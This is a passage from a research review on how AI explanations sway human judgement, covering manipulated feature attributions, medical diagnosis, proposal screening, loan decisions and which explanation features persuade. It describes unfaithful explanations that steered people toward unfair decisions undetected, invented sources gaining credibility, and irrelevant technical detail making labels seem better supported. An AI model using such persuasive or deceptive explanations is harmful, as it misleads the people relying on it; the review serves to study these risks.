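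Lakkaraju and Bastani had to decide in advance which features people would object to. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024), Li and Yin instead had a program learn what influences people. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a piece of text was politically biased or toxic. For each case, they saw an AI's prediction and a feature attribution. The attribution came from SHAP, from a similar method called LIME, or from an altered version of one of them.

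The researchers trained a small neural network on decisions they recorded from 272 people. Given a case, the AI's prediction and a set of attribution scores, the network estimated what a person would decide, and it was right 65% to 79% of the time. A second program then started from random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted that people would make a chosen decision. The only restriction was that the sum of the scores had to support the AI's prediction. The program never queried the AI model, so its scores could not faithfully describe how that model worked.

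Li and Yin first used this method to make people's decisions unfair. They pushed participants towards predicting high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and towards predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Everyone saw the same AI predictions for the same cases, and new participants saw either the manipulated scores or ordinary ones from SHAP or LIME.

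The manipulation worked, though not on every measure. In the income and reoffending tasks, it significantly widened the gap between groups in false positives, such as wrong predictions that someone would reoffend. In the political bias task, it widened the gap in false negatives, such as biased texts that people judged to be unbiased. In the toxicity task, the evidence of an effect was marginal. Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones and trusted the AI to a similar degree, so asking people whether an explanation looks right would not have uncovered the manipulation.

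The same method could also help people answer correctly. Li and Yin combined the AI's predictions with people's independent judgements to estimate the right answer in each case, then chose scores that would lead people towards it. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks, but not in the toxicity task, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. Again, participants did not rate the altered explanations differently from the ordinary ones.

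So an unfaithful explanation can improve decisions, and its effect depends on its designer's aim. The helpful version also needed a good estimate of when the AI was wrong. Instead of steering people with invented scores, a company with such an estimate could show it to them, so they could see why they should doubt an answer. Li and Yin did not compare the two approaches.

### How often people meet such explanations

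These experiments measure how false or empty explanations affect the people who read them. To estimate the harm in everyday use, researchers would also need to know how often an AI is wrong and how often its wrong answers come with a convincing explanation. Suppose a convincing explanation makes people accept 20 more of every 100 wrong answers. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and half of its wrong answers come with a convincing explanation, people accept five extra errors per 1,000 answers (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005). If it is wrong 20% of the time and 90% of its wrong answers come with one, they accept 36 extra errors per 1,000.

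The experiments can't supply these rates, because the researchers decided how many bad explanations to show. Spitzer and colleagues instructed the model to give reasons that did not match its answers, and Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 argue both sides. The researchers' selection could also make the explanations more or less convincing than ordinary ones. Danry and colleagues kept their best text, while Spillner and colleagues based their explanations on random lyrics because ChatGPT's first attempts often contained real knowledge about the songs and seemed too plausible for the experiment.

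How often people see bad explanations may also affect how they react to each one. Someone who sees many wrong answers in half an hour may become suspicious, while someone using a mostly reliable assistant may be less watchful when it gives a false reason. To find out, researchers would need to follow people who use an AI for their own purposes and check a sample of the answers and reasons they receive.

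## Studies of medical diagnosis and innovation screening

In the headline and building experiments, researchers decided which explanations would be wrong. In other studies, the AI made its own mistakes on realistic work, such as diagnosing skin conditions or screening funding applications. Many participants were doctors or other professionals, so these studies also give some evidence on whether knowledge protects people from convincing explanations for wrong answers.

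### Laypeople judging moles

Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI help. The predictions came from a real classifier, but the researchers chose the photographs so that every participant saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones.

One group saw only the prediction and its confidence score. The other groups also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same label, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. The researchers used the first explanation GPT-4V produced.

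The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their answers without AI.

| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Because there were only two possible answers, these changes also show how much more often people agreed with the AI. Text raised agreement the most whether the prediction was right or wrong, and the other kinds of help ranked in the same order in both columns. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI quotes the lead author as putting the effects of the text at about 13% and 21%, in line with these more detailed figures from the 2025 preprint.

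Compared with bare predictions, the text led people to accept 4.8 points more of the right answers and 6.5 points more of the wrong ones. Weighting each change by how often it applied gives the net effect on accuracy:

(10/12 × 4.8) − (2/12 × 6.5) ≈ 2.9 points.

If the effects on people stayed the same, the text would give no advantage with an AI that was right less than about 57.5% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). Those effects might change, since people could notice that a poor AI made many mistakes. The gain is also uncertain, because overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help. The extra loss when the AI was wrong was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035).

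A missed melanoma and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount. In every 100 cases, the text led to about 4 more correct answers when the classifier was right and 1.1 more errors when it was wrong. The text therefore does net harm if each extra error does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each extra correct answer does good. That could easily be the case if many of the extra errors are missed melanomas, which can delay cancer treatment.

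The AI helped people avoid many false alarms, which matter less than missed cancers, but it hardly helped them find melanomas. Across all four kinds of help, accuracy rose by about 11 points on harmless moles and about 6 points overall. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point. False alarms would be more common outside the experiment, however, because far fewer than half of the moles that worry people are melanomas.

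People were also more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT account of the published study. This gave them less reason to seek a second opinion when they needed one.

Zewe also reports that laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, possibly because a general remark about uneven colour fits many moles, so someone comparing it with the photograph will seldom find a mismatch. Xu and colleagues found few invented features in the text, which more often cited a sign of melanoma that was only partly present or hard to see.

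In the preprint, three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right but the explanation scored poorly, people did about 12 points better with text than with heat maps, and 9 points better than with similar photographs. This shows that poor text was more convincing than poor pictures, but it does not compare vague text with specific text. Agreement between the dermatologists' scores was only fair to moderate, so some explanations may be in the wrong group.

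### Doctors and medical students

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of typing three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, including Lyme disease and eczema. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI help, which raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with it.

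This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. Without help, the physicians were right about one time in nine, so they had little accuracy to lose, and a doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another gets the same score. The physicians also didn't follow much of the AI's good advice. With help, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, although the AI was right in nearly four cases out of five. They may have avoided its mistakes partly because they were reluctant to put its answer first. They were more willing to include it among their three answers, and the share of cases in which one of the three was right rose from 16.1% to about 60%.

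Physicians gained the most from bare predictions and the least from text explanations, the reverse of the order for laypeople. The difference was about eight points and could be due to chance (p = 0.268). Physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had text explanations (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08).

A group of 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, which allows a fairer test of expertise. Xu and colleagues called participants *deferential* if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians, a difference that was just statistically significant.

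However, people can meet this definition without following the AI, because they may get the same cases wrong on their own. This could easily happen, since most participants saw only two or three wrong predictions. Deferential laypeople had also been less accurate than the rest before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%), and Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but part of the link comes from the measure itself, since less skilled people are more likely to make the same errors as the AI unaided.

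The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some gave their own diagnosis first, while others saw the advice from the start and then reconsidered the case with it hidden. Once everyone had received the same information, the two groups were about equally accurate. Among laypeople, the share who were deferential was about eight percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but this difference was not statistically significant.

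Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the condition with text. The lead author told Columbia DBMI that seeing text explanations first produced particularly strong deference even in physicians. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, about 19 in each, so a 19-point increase amounts to roughly four people. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is a weak basis for estimating how much the order matters.

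### Explanation formats in radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists did best with a long explanation. The participants were 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Each received 20 real cases from a medical journal. Every case had a few sentences about the patient and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

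A control group worked without AI. The other participants saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The short format gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The second was a *differential diagnosis*, a list of five possible diagnoses from most to least likely, with a brief comment on each. The third was a step-by-step explanation of how the findings led to a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who read step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. The short format added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with the step-by-step format than with the short one, though the margin of error was wide, from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

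Spitzer and colleagues argue that the steps helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the AI's main diagnosis as their own, and it only partly supports this claim.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
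| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step explanations look much safer than lists of five possible diagnoses, which led radiologists to accept 80% of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the five options gave radiologists a false sense of completeness, so they stopped looking for others. Length does not explain the difference, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189.

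However, radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses with the steps than with the short format, accepting about 30% in both cases. They also accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the steps were faulty than when they were sound. In the building experiment, people likewise accepted most of the right answers that came with wrong reasons.

Part of the 7.2-point advantage came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its steps and in 15 when it gave a short answer, a difference that could account for up to five points. Writing out the steps still had a significant benefit in an analysis that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The benefit disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, but this excluded the cases where the AI's help made the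 most difference.

The formats also led GPT-4 to make different mistakes, so the acceptance rates for wrong diagnoses come from different sets of cases. The list's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and some of those errors may have been hard for a radiologist to see. An experiment that gave everyone the same diagnosis and changed only the explanation would avoid this problem. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so their opinions would not have revealed the list's weakness.

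### Screening health proposals

Researchers can usually check a diagnosis against a correct answer, but they can't do this with a proposal for a new health project. Many organisations use AI to help sort such proposals. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment (one conducted during real work) with MIT Solve, a programme that runs yearly competitions for social projects with up to $1 million in funding.

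The 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to a 2024 competition on health equity, making 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal was good enough to go on to the next stage of review. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: working alone, seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal without a rationale, and seeing the recommendation with a written rationale.

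The rationale mattered most for subjective criteria, where evaluators had to use their own judgement, and less for objective criteria, which they could check against facts. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. For objective grounds, the rationale made no significant difference. This fits the idea that people can resist a reason more easily when they can check it against something.

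Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks and found that evaluators who clicked more while considering an AI rejection based on objective criteria were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with a rationale. Closer reading may have exposed faults in the AI's reasons, but people who already disagreed may have clicked more to find evidence for their view.

The researchers counted an evaluator's decision as correct if it matched the verdict of an independent panel. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on the study by the consultancy Okoone, the panel had four experts. A *false negative* was a proposal that the evaluator rejected and the panel would have advanced, and a *false positive* was the reverse.

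"Correct" here means that four experts agreed with the decision, not that the project later succeeded or failed. Experts can misjudge unusual ideas too, and a panel that prefers familiar projects would count some good decisions as mistakes. The study is also limited by its small number of proposals, since the 3,002 decisions average about 63 per proposal. If GPT-4 and the panel disagreed about a dozen proposals, all the study's evidence about wrong advice would come from those twelve.

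Two versions of the study differ on whether AI recommendations with rationales lead to better decisions than no AI, but in neither did rationales improve on bare recommendations. In the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than without it, and that rationales brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions, while evaluators who also saw rationales followed the AI more but did not make better decisions.

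The newer version is also clearer about the harm. Rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, and substantially increased false negatives. Okoone adds that rationales reduced false positives, so the two effects on overall accuracy may have partly cancelled out.

Okoone reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 roughly 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% for those who worked alone, without seeing its recommendations. The recommendation therefore affected overall agreement much more than the rationale did. The rationales seem to have mattered mainly for rejections, an effect that is easy to miss in the overall acceptance rate.

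In a competition, a false negative at this stage may be worse than a false positive. Later reviewers can still turn down a weak proposal that gets through the first round, though this takes some of their time. A rejected proposal gets no second reading, and nobody finds out what it would have achieved. In a fraud check, a wrong approval could be the worse mistake because it could lose money for good, while a wrong rejection might lead only to a further inquiry.

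### Lenders who avoided explanations

In all of these experiments, researchers decided who would see an explanation, but people using an AI at work may be able to choose whether to see one. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found conditions in which people did not look at an available explanation of a high-stakes decision. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* notes that it seems reasonable to expect that they would.

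Participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, with the help of an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. Some explanations showed that the AI had marked borrowers down for being female or not white. Participants who saw this were more likely to overrule the AI's recommendation, even though following it would have been most profitable.

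When participants' bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, they sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, with people wanting to profit from the predictions without knowing that they came from discrimination. The avoidance faded when the explanations appeared purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. This supports Chan's interpretation, because people who just disliked extra reading would have avoided the financial explanations too.

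The loan experiment also shows why a convincing explanation and a useful one can differ. Its explanations made people less willing to accept the AI's advice. A researcher who counted only repaid loans would consider that a failure, but a regulator concerned with discrimination might consider it a success. In the bail study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, by contrast, explanations that hid a model's use of race made legal experts trust the model more.

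A second experiment by Chan found that people also undervalued explanations when they had nothing uncomfortable to avoid. They failed to see that an explanation could help them combine the AI's prediction with information that only they had, even though this would have made their decisions more accurate. For example, a loan officer who knows that an applicant has just started a better job needs an explanation to work out whether the AI has already taken that job into account.

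### Expertise, stakes and workload

Professional knowledge seems to help when it is directly relevant to the case. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI support alone and 82.7% when it included explanations, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

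Lane and colleagues, in contrast, found that rationales affected experts and other evaluators alike. But they counted anyone connected to MIT Solve as an expert, including employees, reviewers and financial sponsors. A sponsor may know the competition well without knowing whether a new health service would work. Expertise is also harder to develop in judging ideas than in diagnosing melanoma, because people who judge moles can learn from biopsy results, but evaluators rarely find out whether the proposals they rejected would have succeeded.

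Even skilled people may defer to an AI on questions that have several reasonable answers. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour at points that called for judgement, and the analysts followed the agent's preference 86% of the time. These choices were not errors, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the agent's reasons from that of its recommendations. The result suggests that physicians who can reject a wrong diagnosis might still follow an AI when choosing which of two acceptable treatments to try first.

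Higher stakes can make people more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer difficult questions or decline. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident.

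When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less and were more accurate. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less than people who had no AI. Because the advice was always wrong, any incentive that made people ignore it would have improved their answers, so the experiments can't show whether higher stakes help people tell good advice from bad or only make them more suspicious of all of it. A reward also affects which information people want to see, and Chan's loan officers responded to theirs by looking at less.

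The evidence on workload is thinner. Ethical Psychology's *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a blog post that reproduces an abstract of the MIT Solve study, links the effect of the rationales to the heavy mental load of rapid screening. But the study compared kinds of AI help, not heavy and light workloads, and its evaluators averaged only about 13 decisions each. The experiment with 50 short biographies is the clearest sign that long sessions matter, though it could not separate fatigue from growing trust.

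The effort each case takes may matter more than the number of cases. A person can look at a photograph of a mole in a few seconds, with or without an explanation beside it. But an evaluator checking a reason for rejecting a proposal may have to reread the whole application, and can avoid that work by accepting the rationale.

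## Which features make an explanation convincing

Most experiments have compared an explanation with none, or compared explanations that differed in several ways at once. They can show that an explanation convinced people, but not which of its features did. To find out, researchers keep the answer the same and change only one feature of the explanation, such as its length or the evidence it cites. Few studies have done this with AI explanations, and most of those asked people for ratings instead of recording their decisions.

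### An experiment that varied four features

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) recruited 205 people from a US university and an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. The researchers instructed the language model Llama 3.3 to write explanations that would persuade people the given answer was correct.

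| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Form of reasoning | Plain statement, what-if case, most important factors, analogy or example, step-by-step reasoning, admission of uncertainty, reframing |
| Evidence | The model's own learned patterns, citations and statistics, equations or proofs |
| Tone | Neutral, flattering, empathetic |
| Format | Plain prose, or visual emphasis such as bold type, bullet points and tables |

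These versions give 126 possible combinations (7 × 3 × 3 × 2). For each combination, Fan and colleagues calculated a *trust miscalibration gap*:

gap = average trust in a wrong answer explained in that style − average trust in the right answer with an ordinary explanation.

If people rate the wrong answer 4.2 and the right one 5.0, the gap is −0.8. Even a gap of zero is bad, because people then trust the wrong answer as much as the right one.

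The gap does not isolate the effect of style, because the two answers also differ in correctness. The paper is also unclear about whether both explanations were styled. Its formula uses a plain explanation for the right answer, but its description of the experiment says both answers used the same template. If the formula is accurate, a positive gap could simply mean that an embellished explanation beat a plain one.

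Fan and colleagues conclude that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. Those averages include only the ratings that people said they based on the explanation, about 65% of the total. The table shows how much the result depends on which ratings are included.

| Ratings included | Wrong answers | Right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
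| All | 4.38 | 4.75 | −0.37 |
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Based on the person's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium questions | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard questions | 4.72 | 4.52 | +0.20 |

People reported their own reason for each rating, and that reason may have depended on whether the answer was right. Someone who recognised an error would probably say they had used their own knowledge. Leaving those ratings out removes many of the cases in which people caught a mistake, so it is not surprising that people trusted right and wrong answers almost equally in the rest.

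The results by difficulty do not have this problem, because GPT-4o had rated the questions' difficulty beforehand. People distrusted wrong answers to easy questions but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones on harder questions. They trusted wrong answers more than right ones in business and in biology and health, but trusted them about a point less than right ones in history, law and mathematics.

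In Fan and colleagues' study, the gap between trust in right answers and trust in wrong ones was larger among more educated people, mostly because they trusted right answers more. Average trust in right answers was 4.63 among people with a high-school diploma and 4.95 among those with a master's degree. Average trust in wrong answers was similar at every level of education, between 4.31 and 4.53. Fan and colleagues describe highly educated people as more resistant to misleading explanations, but in these ratings they were hardly more suspicious of wrong answers.

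Participants did not have to choose an answer, so the ratings do not show how many wrong answers they would have accepted. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate from an AI system they used every day.

### The ranking of combinations

Fan and colleagues also ranked the combinations by their gaps. Step-by-step reasoning with citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis had the highest gap, at +0.91. An analogy with a proof, a neutral tone and visual emphasis had the lowest, at −3.51. The researchers conclude that misleading explanations work best when they resemble an expert's, with authoritative evidence, a neutral tone and reasoning that suits the subject.

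The ranking is weak evidence for this. A neutral tone appears in six of the ten highest combinations and in six of the ten lowest. All ten of the lowest include equations or proofs, but so do five of the highest. Proofs appeared only in mathematics and logic questions, where people were better at spotting wrong answers, which would lower the gap for any combination that included a proof. One combination also appears twice in the bottom ten, with two different gaps.

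Each combination also received few ratings. People rated 826 wrong answers in mathematics and logic. Even if all of these came with proofs, an even spread over the 42 combinations with proofs would give each about 20 ratings. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.9, so an average of 20 ratings has a standard error of about 0.43. If all 42 combinations were equally convincing, chance alone would typically put nearly two points between the highest and lowest averages. An even spread over all 126 combinations would give each about seven ratings, and the difference would then be more than three points.

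The averages for single features are more dependable, because each draws on many more ratings.

### Evidence and sources

Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, compared with an explanation that attributed the answer to patterns the model had learned from data. In mathematics and logic, equations and proofs did about as well. The baseline was close to a placebic explanation because it gave almost no reason for the answer, so the result doesn't show whether citations convince people more than a good argument without them.

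Readers have to trust a citation in running text unless they look it up. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links that people could open. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These people looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. In the experiment that followed, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The experiment measured whether people's final answers matched the AI's.

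| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the AI's answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. When people had both explanations and links, they accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when they saw only the AI's answer.

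The links helped even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more often.

Links can also make an answer more convincing just by being there. Several participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and links raised people's confidence in their final answers even when the AI was wrong. The links in this experiment led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. An AI that supplied irrelevant or invented sources could gain the same credibility without giving readers a way to find its mistakes.

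People's ratings of the explanations would not have shown any of this. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Without links, responses with explanations averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

### Forms of reasoning

In Fan and colleagues' study, the best-rated form of reasoning depended on the subject. Analogies, examples and lists of important factors raised trust in business, history, law and mathematics, but the form made little difference in biology, health and engineering. They suggest that people value a concrete example more when a question calls for interpretation. They compared seven forms of reasoning across six subjects, and with that many comparisons, some of the differences may be due to chance.

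In the radiology experiment, lists misled doctors more often than step-by-step reasoning did. This is some behavioural evidence that an explanation's format affects how convincing it is, though the AI's mistakes also differed between the two formats. In the headline experiment, whether an explanation was logically valid made little difference to what people believed.

An outright contradiction is easier to notice. In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the twelve for right answers did. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

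The contradictions occurred naturally, so the three questions may have differed from the others in ways that also affected acceptance. Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, people still accepted about seven in ten answers when the explanation contained evidence against the answer. The texts were short and needed no special knowledge. A contradiction between two findings in a long medical report would be much harder to notice.

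### Tone

Fan and colleagues found that people generally trusted answers more when the explanation had a neutral tone than when it was flattering or empathetic. A flattering explanation might praise the user for considering the right option, and an empathetic one might acknowledge that investment decisions can feel overwhelming. The differences in trust were smaller in business and politics.

This is a limited test of flattery because people had not answered the question before they read the explanation, so the AI had no opinion to praise. Agreeing with someone's stated view could be far more convincing than complimenting them on a question they did not choose. Sympathy may also seem out of place in an answer to an exam question but welcome in a reply to a worried patient.

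Research on persuasion in general offers some indirect evidence that a dry style does not make an explanation less convincing. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. They judged that people's messages were usually more vivid and emotional, while the models' messages relied more on analysis and information.

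But those messages mostly argued for positions on subjects such as politics and vaccination, and did not explain an AI's answer. Only one of the twelve results in the meta-analysis measured behaviour, and it did not test the effect of tone. The closest behavioural evidence on AI explanations comes from the experiment in which extremely persuasive text raised acceptance less than neutral text, although the two kinds of text may have differed in more than tone.

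### Length and expressed confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied length and confidence separately. In their main test, 179 people each saw 40 exam or trivia questions, each with an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right but did not decide whether to accept it.

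The explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability by calculating how often a person gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

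Longer explanations usually give more reasons, and the experiment did not separate the effect of length from that of the number of reasons. Both may matter. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, earlier research found that people prefer longer explanations and ones that name more causes.

With all three models, explanations that sounded more confident strongly raised the probabilities people gave. The explanations also differed in content, since those that began with "I am not sure" often went on to give reasons for doubt. One of them, about two carts that collide and stick together, cast doubt on a correct answer by wrongly suggesting that the carts might move in different directions.

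Confident wording can be informative if the model sounds sure only when it is likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues calculated models' internal confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. This internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 for discriminating between right and wrong answers. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6, so most of that information did not reach them. The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

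Their decisions did not improve, though. On the exam questions, people also had to choose an answer, and they agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to answer such questions, which had four options, so if they doubted the AI's answer, they still had to choose among the other three.

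### Technical language

The best-known experiments on technical language predate modern language models. In 2008, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people short accounts of psychological findings, such as the tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that you know. Good explanations gave a cause, such as people's difficulty in switching to someone else's point of view, while bad ones only restated the finding, much like placebic explanations. Some versions added the irrelevant detail that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

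People rated how satisfying they found explanations, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 people without training and to 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not to 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with it.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people. The neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. Among 887 students who had rated one example in lectures between 2008 and 2022, however, irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 (on a scale from −2 to 2) and barely changed that of the bad one. They also describe a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found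 a mild but reliable effect among laypeople.

Difficult words may not cause the effect. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a research review, reports that the effect did not depend on jargon or on the length of the explanation. People may instead prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science. Väth and colleagues cite a study that found a similar preference in several fields.

An AI could exploit this by adding a sentence about pigment cells to its explanation of a melanoma label. The sentence might be true of every mole and still make the label seem better supported. This is a guess based on ratings of psychology texts. None of these experiments used AI explanations or asked people to make a decision.

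### Narrative form

A program can turn a feature attribution into a list of sentences, such as "income lowered the score". *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes this kind of description from a *narrative*, which connects the features and the decision through causes and effects. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues had GPT-4 write narratives from SHAP scores. In one, GPT-4 wrote that a student's poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus". SHAP can show that a model used the student's health, but not how health affects schoolwork.

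In 93.2% of cases, laypeople said the story gave a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction, and data scientists said so in 77.8%. These results are ratings, and the text stated whether the prediction had been correct, so the results can't show whether a story would lead people to accept a wrong prediction.

Another survey of 68 people compared the stories with SHAP charts for loan decisions. With a story, 83.8% picked the right summary of why the model had reached its decision, compared with 33.8% with a chart. Participants also made their own hypothetical loan decisions, which matched the model's 44.1% of the time with either format. The stories helped people understand the model without making them more likely to agree with it, though a survey this small could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

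The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of narrative, because it tested stories against charts rather than plain sentences. To do that, researchers would need to give people the same facts as a story and as a list.

Five of the data scientists complained that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct. *How good is my story?* (2024), a paper on how to evaluate such narratives, treats these assumptions as a separate problem from faithfulness, because nobody can check them against the attribution scores. Some errors are easier to check, as in a published example where the story describes a loan applicant as living in "their own house" although the table above it lists the housing as rented.

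### Visual display

Fan and colleagues used "visual emphasis" mostly to mean formatting such as bold type, bullet points and tables. Visual emphasis made little difference to trust except in mathematics and logic, where it raised ratings, perhaps because a clear layout makes a calculation easier to follow.

In four experiments with 385 students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience text made explanations seem better, but adding brain images to the text had no further effect. In *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, Farah and Hook also found little support for the once common claim that brain images are unusually persuasive.

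In the mole experiment, which measured decisions, pictures raised acceptance less than text did.

### The evidence for each feature

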